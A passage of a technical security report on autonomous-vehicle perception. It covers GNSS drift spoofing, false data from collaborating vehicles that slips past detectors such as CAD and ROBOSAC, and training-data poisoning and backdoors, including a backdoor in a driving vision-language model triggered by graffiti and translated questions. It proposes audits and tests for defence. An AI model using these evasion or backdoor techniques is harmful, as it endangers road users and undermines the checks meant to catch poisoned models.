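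These attacks were tested only on recordings and in simulation, not on a real car. In the simulator, a car running the complete Apollo software hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Attempts from neighbouring starting points in the same recording are also far from independent. Five of the six recordings had no map for LiDAR matching, so the researchers substituted perfect LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder. The attack also succeeded against two other filters in every attempt, but random false positions caused off-road deviations in them more than 95% of the time, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-tuned filter would perform.

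### Proposed mitigations

Shen and colleagues consider better spoofing detection, but note that advanced spoofers can evade many existing methods. Cryptographic authentication would stop an adversary from forging signals, but not from recording and replaying real ones. More accurate LiDAR matching would lead to fewer uncertain periods, but the sensors they tested were already high-end.

Their most practical suggestion is to compare the position with lane markings seen by a camera. A car that has drifted 0.9 m sideways should appear off-centre in its lane. The check has to allow for deliberate lane changes and worn markings. An adversary can also attack lane detection. Even if the check works perfectly, it leaves the car without a trustworthy position, perhaps in the middle of a motorway. Using the camera to correct the position is harder, because the correction is another fusion step that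 an adversary might take over.

In their 2026 review, Khan and colleagues still list limited real-world testing, short evaluations and a lack of defences that check sensors against each other as gaps in research on vehicle perception. Short evaluations are a particular problem for studying drift attacks, which may not succeed until the right conditions arise.

### A drift test for the van

The security team can replay recorded drives through the van's position filter and add a slowly growing error to the satellite fixes. It should repeat the test with the attack starting at each second of the recording, since an attack that fails at one moment may succeed half a minute later. Artificial data without noise would make the filter look much safer than it is.

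For each run, the team records:

- how long the estimate takes to go wrong by 0.75 m
- whether any alarm sounds first, and how much time remains for the van to stop
- whether the filter rejects the honest LiDAR positions
- how long the filter takes to recover after the false fixes end

The results are more useful if the team groups them by the LiDAR's reported confidence. The overall success rate might be only 5% even if nearly every attempt succeeds on one stretch of the route, such as a wide square with few features to match. As in the one-sensor tests, the team should also repeat the runs with the satellite input switched off, to see whether ignoring that input would be a sensible response to an alarm.

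### Interference in the air and at sea

Interference with satellite positioning is already common. According to the airline association IATA (2026), reports of jamming, which drowns out satellite signals, rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose by 193%.

Interference reports depend on crews noticing the interference and reporting it. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) also gives data recorded automatically on aircraft, which show 39.9 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. This is a 43% rise over two years, nearly all of it between 2023 and 2024. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts only 0.77 reported interference events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024. Some recorded losses may have other causes, such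 as solar storms, so the gap between the two rates does not measure underreporting exactly.

The recorded losses are a poor measure of spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep producing a position. IATA is still developing a separate measure of spoofing. False positions sometimes appear in the cockpit without warning.

National figures depend on reporting rules too. India's government told its parliament of 1,951 cases of GNSS interference between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. The count began only when the regulator required airlines to report cases. For shipping, Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards. That count predates their 2020 paper, so it doesn't show how often ships encounter interference today.

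IATA's director general credits redundant systems with keeping flights safe despite the interference. The association advises crews to compare their position with radio beacons, inertial navigation, visual references and air traffic control, which serve as the second, uncompromised source in the drift example. This supports using independent sources, but it is a weak guide to the van, which has no pilot and no controller to ask. IATA also identifies military forces as the largest source of deliberate, debilitating interference. Such interference affects everyone in an area, whereas the attack that Shen and colleagues designed follows one vehicle and adapts to its movements. The reports would also omit any slow drift that nobody noticed.

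The van's threat model allows up to 10 minutes of satellite interference, but the effects may last longer. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that aircraft receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. The van's receiver may behave differently, so the team should measure its recovery time for the threat model.

None of these figures measure how a learned model responds to a false position. If the van's detector uses the map to estimate where pedestrians are likely to be, for example, the team needs a separate test of what the detector misses when the map is shifted by a metre.

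## Testing fusion with data from other vehicles and sensor nodes

A vehicle can also fuse data that it did not measure itself. In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside sensor nodes share what they observe, so a van can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry. An adversary who controls one of these participants can send the van false data without deceiving its sensors or breaking into its network.

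Message authentication does not stop a vehicle from sending false data. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can change the data before the vehicle's software wraps them in a protected message, so the false data carry a valid signature. Secure hardware could attest that unmodified software produced the message, but *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) considers it too slow for real-time sharing. Authentication is still necessary because without it one attacker could pose as several vehicles.

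### False points, features and boxes

Participants can share raw data (early fusion), features (mid-level fusion) or detected bounding boxes (late fusion). Zhang, Jin and colleagues attacked all three in simulated traffic. They used 300 scenarios to test adding a fake vehicle and 300 to test removing a real one. Each scenario had three to five connected vehicles, including the attacker. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

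| Data shared | Invent a vehicle | Remove a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attacker who shares LiDAR points has to send a believable point cloud. To add a fake car, the software calculates where each of the attacker's real laser beams would have hit it. Removing a real car is harder because honest vehicles still send points from its surface. Replacing the attacker's own points on the car with points on the ground made the car disappear in only 5% of cases. The full attack covers the car with false points in an optimised shape that stops the detector from recognising it.

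Features have no such physical limits. Every participant also runs the same detector, so the attacker has a copy and can calculate which changes will have the most effect.

An attacker needs no skill to invent a bounding box. Removing a car's box almost never works if an honest vehicle reports the same car, because the fusion step keeps that vehicle's box. But the attacker can still displace it. Zhang, Zhang and Mao note that a shifted box can override the correct one when the software merges overlapping detections.

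The success criteria were lenient. An invented vehicle counted as a success if the detected box overlapped the chosen place at all, so the table is weak evidence of how precisely an attacker can position it.

The researchers also recorded data from three real vehicles on a test site and replayed the attacks on those recordings. In one scenario, false LiDAR points made a nonexistent car appear to cross the victim's path in 76% of frames over five seconds, and the Baidu Apollo software stopped to let it pass. In another, the attack hid an approaching car for the first 45 frames. Apollo detected it only in the last five frames, too late to avoid a collision.

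### Half a metre at a time

Zhang, Jin and colleagues proposed a defence called CAD, in which each vehicle shares a map that marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. CAD raises an alarm if a detected object's box sits on ground that an honest vehicle marked as free, or if an occupied patch has no box. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%, but its results table gives 81% to 84% for the individual attacks, so the lower figures are safer for planning. CAD needs at least one honest vehicle that can see the place in question. In the simulated scenarios, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim.

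Like most such checks, CAD looks for large contradictions, and it ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m². Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore slightly shifted the apparent positions of real cars instead of inventing or removing cars. If a car 4 m long appears 0.5 m too far to the side, the conflict covers only 2 m². The attacker repeats the shift over several frames, and the victim's tracking software wrongly registers a lane change, much as it misjudged the pedestrian at the kerb.

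The table shows the share of these attacks that each of four defences detected in simulated traffic. Each defence was set to raise false alarms in 5% of clean cases, so an alarm that went off at random at that rate would detect 5% of the attacks.

| Defence | Single frames, shifts of 0.5–2 m | Sequences, shifts of up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 46.7–72.7% | 5.0–13.1% |
| LUCIA | 6.7–10.3% | 4.8–8.5% |
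| MADE | 8.3–9.3% | 6.8–7.5% |
| PoseGuard | 96.0–99.3% | 57.6–83.8% |

LUCIA and MADE are meant to detect partners whose features are unusual overall. A feature map has about 140,000 locations, and shifting one car changes well under 1% of them, too few to make the features unusual overall. Zhang, Zhang and Mao's PoseGuard instead compares the features around each car that could affect the vehicle's path.

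PoseGuard mostly detects the amplification that attackers use to outweigh honest partners. Without amplification, the single-frame attack still moved the box to roughly the intended place in 42% to 68% of simulated cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of those attempts. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could therefore skip amplification and succeed less often, but with a much smaller chance of detection.

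The effect on driving is less certain. According to the abstract, the attack triggers safety-critical behaviour in up to 50% of scenarios. That figure comes from simulated traffic and counts cases where the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 m. On recordings from real vehicles, the rate was 7% to 11%. In a driving simulator where the victim could react, it braked for no reason in 9 of 12 runs and braked late for a real obstacle in 4 of 10. Those runs had only two connected vehicles, the victim and the attacker, so no other honest vehicle could contradict the false data.

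### Five nodes with two liars

Suppose five nodes report the distance to a stopped van. Three work normally and report 39, 40 and 41 m, while an attacker makes the other two report 90 m. The average is 60 m, but the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 41 m.

A single false report can move the average of five reports by any amount, because every 100 m added to that report moves the average by 20 m. The median stays between the lowest and highest honest reports as long as fewer than half of the reports are false. The same limit applies to a majority vote on whether the van is there. If three of the five reports are false, the adversary controls both the median and the vote.

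Learned fusion can behave much more like the average. In one example from Zhang, Zhang and Mao, honest features largely outweighed the attacker's at normal strength, and the detected box overlapped the attacker's chosen position by only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attacker multiplied its features by 1.5, the overlap rose to 0.71. Much stronger amplification distorted the box, which put a practical limit on the attacker's influence in that model.

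The median's protection also depends on all five nodes measuring the same thing, and nodes in different places often don't. One may detect the front of the van and another its rear. If three nodes send genuine reports of 37, 40 and 43 m, an attacker who controls the other two can move the median to either 37 or 43 m.

Blocked views are a bigger problem. If a lorry hides a pedestrian from two of the three honest nodes, only one honest node can report the pedestrian, and the two dishonest nodes outvote it. The limit of "fewer than half" applies to the nodes that can see the object, which may be far fewer than the nodes in the network. The software must also distinguish places that are empty from places a node cannot see, as CAD's maps do, or honest nodes with blocked views will vote with the dishonest ones.

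Even without an attacker, a majority rule can defeat the purpose of sharing data. If only two of five nodes can see a pedestrian and the system counts the other three as votes against, it discards a correct warning.

Colluding nodes can make their false reports look more reliable than the honest ones. In the example with honest reports of 37, 40 and 43 m, a rule that trusts the nodes in closest agreement would choose two colluding nodes that both report 46 m. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, warn that several attackers can create a similar false consensus among shared features. Their defence checks each partner's features as a whole, in small regions, and against the layout that the receiving vehicle sees. With four attackers, it kept average precision at 0.69, although a box needed an overlap of only 0.3 to count as correct. The attackers worked independently, so the test doesn't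 show how well the defence resists a coordinated group.

An attacker can also get around a vote among vehicles by sending false data only to the victim. Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out that the other vehicles then have nothing suspicious to report.

### Searching for an honest group

Instead of combining everyone's data, a vehicle can look for a group of partners that contains no attacker. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, do this with a method called ROBOSAC:

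1. The vehicle runs its detector on its own data.
2. It picks a random group of partners and runs the detector again with their data included.
3. It compares the two lists of boxes. If they are similar enough, it accepts the group's result.
4. If not, it draws another group. When it reaches its limit on draws, it uses only its own data.

Suppose one of five partners is an attacker and the vehicle draws pairs. There are 10 possible pairs, and 6 of them contain only honest partners, so each draw has a 0.6 chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean pair in *N* draws is:

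1 − 0.4^*N*

Five draws give 98.98% and six give 99.6%, so it takes six to pass 99%.

The formula that Li and colleagues use gives five draws for groups of two. It multiplies the share of honest partners by itself, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as if picking one honest partner did not change the odds for the next. The error grows with the size of the group. For groups of four, their formula gives nine draws, but the exact chance that all four partners are honest is 0.2, so it takes 21 draws to have more than a 99% chance of finding such a group. In their experiment, nine draws were enough in 89% of frames, close to the 87% that the exact calculation predicts.

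A vehicle can avoid many of these tests by never testing the same group twice. A single attacker belongs to only 4 of the 10 pairs, so any five different pairs include at least one without the attacker. Testing five different groups of four also suffices, because there are only five such groups and one of them excludes the attacker.

The number of draws needed depends on how many attackers there are, which a vehicle rarely knows. ROBOSAC can estimate the number of attackers by first trusting all participants and then trying smaller groups. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) uses a sampling method that does not need the share of attackers in advance.

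Recognising a group without attackers is harder than selecting one. Honest partners are supposed to add objects that the vehicle cannot see, so the two lists should differ somewhat, and an attacker can make false changes small enough to pass as normal differences. Li and colleagues tested attacks that caused many false detections at once. They warned in 2023 that a subtler attack might get past the check, though they knew of none. Zhang, Zhang and Mao have since built one, and ROBOSAC detected at most 5% of the cars they shifted.

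Each draw also takes time. On the graphics card that Li and colleagues used, the detector took 17 ms with the vehicle's own data and 27 ms with partners' data. Six draws take 17 + 6 × 27 = 179 ms, during which a van at 10 m/s travels 1.8 m. A vehicle that processes 10 frames per second has only 100 ms per frame, which is enough for three draws and a 93.6% chance of finding a clean pair. On average, though, the first clean pair turns up after 1.7 draws.

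ROBOSAC also assumes that the vehicle's own data are correct. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption because an attacker may have spoofed the vehicle's LiDAR. Its method compares each result with the one from the last frame that passed the check. In the paper's tests, the similarity between consecutive results was normally about 0.8 and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. In each frame, the software splits all the vehicles into two groups and checks both. Over time, it identifies the vehicles that keep appearing in groups that fail.

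The method needs about 2.5 checks per frame on average, however many vehicles there are, and it restored precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. But it assumes that the first frame is correct, and comparing each frame with the last could miss a slow drift.

### Partners that behave well first

A vehicle that meets the same partners repeatedly can keep a trust score for each one, based on how often its past data agreed with other evidence. A simple score is:

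trust = (consistent frames + 1) / (all frames + 2)

A partner with 98 consistent frames and no inconsistent ones has a score of 0.99. If it then starts sending false data, its score takes another 98 frames to fall to 0.5, even if the vehicle detects every false frame. At 10 frames per second, an attacker who sends consistent data for about 10 seconds can then send false data for about 10 more seconds and still be trusted.

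Giving old frames less weight shortens this delay. If the weight of past evidence falls by 10% with every new frame, the trust score of a partner with a long honest record drops below 0.5 after seven false frames, or 0.7 seconds. But a partner with a long record of false frames can also get back above 0.5 with seven honest ones. A designer can make trust quicker to lose than to regain, although an honest vehicle with a briefly obscured sensor would then be shut out for longer.

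The bigger weakness is that a trust score can fall only if the vehicle detects the false data. An attacker can report a hundred cars accurately and shift the reported position of one. In the tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, the average score that LUCIA gave the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. MATE, which updates its trust scores over time, detected at most 5% of the attacks.

Intermittent attackers are also a problem for methods that try to identify attackers permanently. Yu and colleagues' proof that attackers are eventually excluded assumes that a true attacker never belongs to a group that passes the check. An attacker who sends honest data in some of the checked frames could break that assumption. ROBOSAC runs at 36.8 frames per second instead of 14.2 when the partners stay the same, because it can stop checking once it has found enough honest ones. An attacker who sends honest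 data until the checks stop could then send false data without being checked.

Some newer methods adjust trust as attacks change. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes one that learns how well each pair of participants should agree, given what both can see. A security team should test any such method against attackers that send honest data for one second, ten seconds or several minutes before sending false data, and record how many false frames the vehicle accepts in each case.

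### Discarding the data or keeping the view

A vehicle can avoid every attack in this section by ignoring its partners' data, but it then misses objects that only their sensors can detect. Li and colleagues measured both effects in one scene of 100 frames with six vehicles. The table gives average precision, counting a box as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5.

| Data used | Average precision |
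|---|---|
| One attacker among five partners, no defence | 0.397 |
| The vehicle's own data only | 0.635 |
| ROBOSAC, at most 1 draw per frame | 0.698 |
| ROBOSAC, at most 7 draws per frame | 0.773 |
| Three honest partners | 0.780 |
| Five honest partners | 0.813 |

A vehicle did much worse when it trusted every partner than when it trusted none. Compared with using five honest partners, ignoring all partners reduced performance by 0.178, whereas using three honest ones reduced it by only 0.033. In this scene, a vehicle could drop one or two suspicious partners with little loss as long as it kept the others.

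If only one vehicle or sensor node can detect a pedestrian behind a lorry, discarding its data removes the pedestrian from the fused data. Zhang, Zhang and Mao suggest that a vehicle could ignore outside data wherever its own sensors have a good enough view, but they consider how to do this without losing hidden objects an unsolved problem.

One compromise is to let other vehicles and sensor nodes add objects but never remove or move an object that the vehicle has detected itself. An attacker could then make the vehicle brake for an object that isn't there, but could not hide a pedestrian that the vehicle had detected. If an unconfirmed report describes an object in a place the vehicle can't see, the vehicle could slow down until its own sensors can see there. This limits the harm from a false report without discarding a true one, although an attacker could still delay the vehicle by repeating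 the false report at every junction.

The team should test two versions of the same scene, in which a pedestrian is hidden from the vehicle. In the first, the only partner that can see the pedestrian reports truthfully but has a low trust score. In the second, a highly trusted partner falsely reports that the space is empty.

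## Checking training data for poisoning and backdoors

A false measurement sent to a vehicle usually affects only one drive. If the company records that drive and trains its next model on the recording, the same measurement can affect every vehicle that runs the new model. An adversary can also alter the training data directly, months before the model is in use.

Researchers have studied poisoning and backdoor attacks less than attacks on models in use. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys attacks on language models that also process images, audio or video. Of the 65 works it describes in detail, only 11 deal with attacks on training.

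### How data reach the model

The delivery company would probably record its own routes and add public datasets such as nuScenes or KITTI. It might use a simulator for rare or dangerous events, and start from an image encoder that another organisation had trained.

Different people can tamper with each of these sources. Anyone on the street can put an object in front of a recording vehicle. Changing a public dataset requires access to the copy that the company downloads. Someone who can edit a simulator's object library can alter thousands of scenes at once, with labels that match perfectly. Pretrained encoders are often trained on a single modality, and Jain and colleagues point out that these encoders pass their weaknesses on to the larger model.

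An attacker can also poison training data through its labels. Drawing boxes by hand is slow, so a company may use one sensor to label another's data. For example, a LiDAR detector finds the objects, software projects the detector's boxes into the camera image, and the camera model trains on those boxes as if they were correct.

Suppose an adversary has corrupted the LiDAR labeller so that it reports a pedestrian wherever it detects a short post with a reflective collar. The camera model then learns to classify these posts as pedestrians. If the posts appear in 2% of a million frames, the labeller produces at least 20,000 false labels, although every recording is genuine. The camera model would make the same mistake in a vehicle without LiDAR. In a vehicle with both sensors, both detectors would report a pedestrian, so each would appear to confirm the other. This example is inferred from how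 automatic labelling works. In the studies described below, the adversary changes the data or the model directly rather than through a labeller.

### Mask, trigger and changed label

*BadFusion* gives the usual formula for putting a trigger into an image:

*x*′ = *t* ⊙ *m* + *x* ⊙ (1 − *m*)

Here *x* is the original image, *t* is the trigger, and *m* is the mask, a grid that contains 1 where the trigger replaces the image and 0 where the image stays the same. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The adversary also replaces the true label *y* with a false label *y*′.

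The developer unknowingly trains the fusion model *f* on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

Σ over poisoned examples of *L*(*f*(*x*_lidar, *x*′_camera), *y*′) + Σ over clean examples of *L*(*f*(*x*_lidar, *x*_camera), *y*)

The first sum teaches the model the backdoor, and the second keeps it accurate on ordinary data.

A small visual trigger can be enough to fool a backdoored model that uses only a camera. In *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration, a model misclassified more than 98% of traffic signs that carried a trigger about the size of a sticky note.

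### Getting an image trigger through fusion

*BadFusion* attacks detectors that attach image features to the matching LiDAR points. LiDAR points are sparse, so most of the trigger's pixels have no matching point and are dropped. A 15-by-15 trigger has 225 pixels, but usually only 25 to 35 remain, even when the trigger is carefully placed. Different pixels remain from frame to frame because the LiDAR points fall in different places. The model therefore has trouble learning to connect the trigger with the false label.

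Three older image attacks succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time on the Focals Conv-F detector. On MVX-Net, they made the model shrink bounding boxes whether or not the trigger was present. This reduced its mAP on clean data from 0.938 to between 0.189 and 0.650, a drop that any acceptance test would reveal.

The BadFusion attack places the trigger on the part of the vehicle where LiDAR points are densest, so that more of its pixels remain after fusion. The trigger is one solid colour, so it matters less which pixels remain. An adversary in traffic may not have the victim's LiDAR data, so the attack uses a separate detector trained to predict the densest area from the camera image alone. The adversary does not need to know the fusion model or control its training.

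The researchers poisoned 15% of the KITTI training data. In the poisoned examples, they shrank each targeted car's box by 75%. An attack succeeded if the model drew a smaller box when the trigger was present.

| Detector | mAP, never poisoned | mAP, poisoned, no trigger | mAP, poisoned, with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.031 | 95.28% |
| Focals Conv-F | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.280 | 90.54% |
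| EPNet | 0.944 | 0.957 | 0.083 | 92.44% |

The paper's text gives 94.30% for EPNet, but its results table lists that figure for a version of the attack that uses the victim's LiDAR data.

Two of the three detectors scored slightly higher on clean data after poisoning, so checking for a drop in accuracy is not a reliable way to detect it. An attack's success also depends on the details of fusion. EPNet calculates the image features for each LiDAR point partly from neighbouring pixels, so more of the trigger gets through. Two of the older attacks already succeeded against it in 92% and 95% of cases.

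The researchers also made cars disappear from MVX-Net's output in 90% to 95% of cases. They trained this behaviour by doubling or halving the coordinates of the car's box. They thought deleting the box would be ineffective because the model would then have no false box to learn from. However, the MOBA attack described earlier deletes boxes, so a security team should look for both altered coordinates and missing boxes.

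The attack's success rate depends on its settings. With 20% of the data poisoned, the success rate against MVX-Net fell to 91.5%. With a trigger 20 pixels wide and 15% of the data poisoned, it fell to 62%. Choosing different examples to poison reduced it to 61%. The researchers inserted the trigger digitally and measured success only on clearly visible cars that the unpoisoned model detected accurately, so the results don't show how well a real sticker would work in traffic.

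The attack on MVX-Net still succeeded against three defences that don't inspect the training data. Its success rate was 94.94% when noise was added to the images, 94.98% with JPEG compression, and 93.05% after strong regularisation (which pushes the model's parameters away from their old values) followed by further training.

### Graffiti, translated questions and traffic manoeuvres

Besides a coloured square, a trigger can be graffiti combined with a change of language. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (April 2026) attacked DriveVLM, a vision-language model that answers questions about a driving scene. They used an image generator to paint graffiti on walls in the training images, and translated the matching questions from English into another language, such as Chinese. The model was meant to give the adversary's chosen output when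 both the graffiti and the other language were present.

The larger version of DriveVLM gave the malicious output in 75% of cases with 2.5% of the data poisoned, 95% with 5% poisoned and 100% with 10% poisoned. The average of these rates is 90%, which the paper's abstract wrongly presents as the result for 10% poisoning. The model never gave the malicious output on clean examples.

The graffiti contributed little to this. As the only trigger, it succeeded in 12% of cases on average, compared with 95% for translated questions alone. Each success rate for a single poisoning level is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with only 20 triggered examples per test. If so, the gap between 95% and the combined attack's 90% is three answers out of 60.

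Poisoning also raised some scores on clean inputs. BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 57.1 to between 58.7 and 67.2 on the larger model, while two other scores fell slightly. A customer who compared the scores would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. The study did not test any defences, and it measured answers to questions rather than how a car drives.

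*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoor attacks on driving models that learned from recorded experience. The trigger is the movement of other vehicles. Chen and colleagues tested five such models with six combinations of trigger and target action. They also trained the models on similar movements that should not activate the backdoor, which makes accidental discovery less likely. Camera, LiDAR and radar would presumably all measure the manoeuvre correctly, so comparing the sensors would not reveal the attack.

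### Provenance and label checks

A data audit should start with provenance, a record of where each file came from and who has changed it. For every frame, the company records the source vehicle or supplier, the date, the calibration and the version of the labeling software. It also calculates a cryptographic hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes. Before each training run, software checks the files against the signed list.

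Signing the data makes later changes detectable. If a labeller turns out to be corrupt, the company can also find and remove every label that labeller produced. But the company can unknowingly sign data that are already poisoned, just as another vehicle can sign a message that contains a false position.

The next step is to check whether the labels agree with the sensors. Every box around a car should contain LiDAR points and line up with a car in the image. Software should also look for objects without boxes, or it will miss deleted labels.

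This check should work well against BadFusion, although the paper does not test it, because the LiDAR data in the attack's poisoned examples are genuine. If a car is 20 m straight ahead, the attack moves its box to 10 m or 40 m, where the car has no LiDAR points. A box that is 75% too small leaves out many of the car's points.

The check must use a different sensor from the one that produced the label. In the reflective-post example, the false boxes would fit the LiDAR data perfectly because the labeller drew them from those data, so a person or a separately trained camera model would have to check them.

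Label checks also miss poisoned data that is correctly labeled. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They put a small patch on 1,500 images whose captions contained the word "banana" and left the captions unchanged. The model still learned to associate the patch with bananas, and the attack succeeded in 84% of cases. A method designed to find poison during training found only 3 of the 1,500 images. When the captions were false, the same method found 65% of images with a visible patch.

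The same could happen in driving data. An adversary could put a certain sticker on hundreds of parked cars, which are then correctly labeled "parked". The model may learn to associate the sticker with "parked" and misclassify a moving car that carries it. If the adversary uses real stickers, the images, LiDAR data and labels are all genuine and consistent.

### Outliers and duplicates

Individual examples may look normal even when the group does not. If someone gives 200 unrelated photographs the caption "a photo of a banana", each caption might pass as a mistake, but together they form a pattern.

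Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, published a filter in September that searches for such patterns before training. It calculates six features for each image-text pair:

- whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts
- whether pairs with similar texts also have similar images
- how far the result depends on whether the search follows similar images or similar texts first
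- how much similarity is lost when moving from one modality to the other
- how common the text's most frequent phrase is in the whole dataset
- whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit similar images better

TraceGuard combines these features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the most suspicious 10%. It uses these counts to determine which pairs to remove and how many, then refines the selection by checking for shared phrases or sudden gaps in the feature values. Users do not need to know which attack was used or what share of the data is poisoned.

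Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the filtered data, the attack's success measure was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks, though one of these had barely worked without a defence.

A high removal rate can still leave enough poison for an attack to work. The filter removed 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without the filter.

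TraceGuard also missed BadCLIP++ poison at all four tested rates below 5%. An adversary who knew about the filter could vary the wording of the poisoned texts. For one attack, using two alternative phrasings reduced the share of poison the filter removed to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

The filter discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in a clean dataset from mixed sources. At its average removal rates, a million frames containing 1,000 poisoned ones would lose 984 of the poisoned frames and about 54,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the discarded frames would be poisoned. The rest might include rare but important scenes, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder, so someone should review what the filter removes.

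Li, Xiao and colleagues tested only image-text data. A team could compare neighbouring examples in camera and LiDAR data in a similar way, but the phrase-based features have no direct equivalent there, and the team would have to measure the filter's performance again. A poisoned scene that looks ordinary in both modalities may not stand out in such a comparison.

A simple search for duplicates can also help by finding the same small patch in unrelated scenes. Consecutive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so the search should compare frames from different drives. This search will miss a trigger whose appearance changes, such as generated graffiti.

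### Searching the model for a trigger

After training, a team can use the poisoning formula in reverse. It picks a false output *y*′ and searches for the smallest patch that produces it:

minimise over *t* and *m*: average over *x* of *L*(*f*(*x*_lidar, *x*′_camera), *y*′) + *λ* × size(*m*)

The number *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patches. If a tiny patch makes the model shrink almost every car's box, while other false outputs need much larger patches, the model may have a backdoor. The search must use the complete fusion model, because a patch that affects the image encoder may have no effect once the image features are attached to LiDAR points.

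Finding a small patch that fools a model does not prove the model was poisoned, because Cheng and colleagues' printed patches fooled unpoisoned models. The search also covers only the kind of trigger it can construct, so a search for image patches will not find triggers such as a translated question, a manoeuvre by another car or an object that changes only the LiDAR data.

### Retraining on trusted data

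Further training on trusted data can weaken a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger. Bansal and colleagues tested this on CLIP models trained on 3 million image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They retrained the models on 100,000 clean pairs. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Trigger | Before retraining | Ordinary retraining | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.94% | 99.8% | 10.46% |
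| Faint pattern blended into the image | 99.45% | 99.0% | 9.8% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.17% | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| Visible patch, true caption | 83.58% | 70.12% | 11.08% |

Ordinary retraining, which again taught the model to match images with captions, hardly helped. CleanCLIP also trains the model to recognise altered versions of the same image and, separately, altered versions of the same caption. This weakens the link between a patch in the image and a word in the caption. CleanCLIP reduced accuracy only slightly, from 19.06% to 18.10%, in the test with the visible patch.

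The amount of trusted data matters, since the visible patch still worked 53% of the time with only 10,000 clean pairs. Training the image encoder on 50,000 images with verified class labels reduced the success rate of all four attacks to below 0.2%. Adversarial training instead prepares a model for changed inputs.

Trusted data can be hard to obtain. Bansal and colleagues took their clean pairs from a public dataset that they assumed was clean, though they acknowledged that poisoning such datasets is practical. A company that retrains on its own fleet recordings may train the model on the same poisoned examples again. Reflective posts with false labels would also be in the "trusted" set unless someone had checked those labels independently.

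### Testing pretrained parts

A company that downloads a pretrained encoder has usually never seen the training data. To show how an adversary could exploit this, Bansal and colleagues took a public CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs and trained it further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack then succeeded in 94.6% of cases, while accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. Retraining with CleanCLIP reduced the attack's success to 17%. A signed hash would reveal that somebody had replaced the original file, but it wouldn't help if the original publisher is the adversary.

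Some models are particularly hard to test because they contain many smaller models. A SuperNet is a network from which a vehicle can select a subnetwork to suit the conditions, such as a slower, more accurate one in a storm. One SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks, which share parameters. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a backdoor that works only when the vehicle selects a particular subnetwork or a closely related one.

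Ordinary poisoning spreads through the shared parameters, so testing almost any subnetwork would reveal it. VillainNet measures how similar each subnetwork is to the target and uses that similarity during training to keep the malicious behaviour out of the others. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time in the target. A defender had to test 66 subnetworks on average to find it, and up to 250 for the most precisely targeted attacks.

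If each random draw has a 1 in 66 chance of finding the backdoor, a defender needs 66 draws on average to find it, but 197 for a 95% chance of success. A company whose van uses only four subnetworks may be able to avoid this search by testing all four and blocking the rest.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested image classifiers for small photographs and traffic signs, so their figures may not hold for fusion systems. The adversary also needs more access than in BadFusion, because the attack changes the training process as well as the data. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that a malicious supplier, an insider or malware on the training servers could provide that access.

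A company could also train two versions of the van's detector, using encoders from unrelated suppliers, and compare their outputs on the same recordings. This might reveal a backdoor in one encoder if the recordings contain the trigger, but it would miss poison in the driving data used to train both versions.

### How many frames to review

People should also review a random sample of the training frames. If a share *p* of the frames is poisoned and the reviewer recognises every poisoned frame, the chance of finding at least one among *n* random frames is:

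1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

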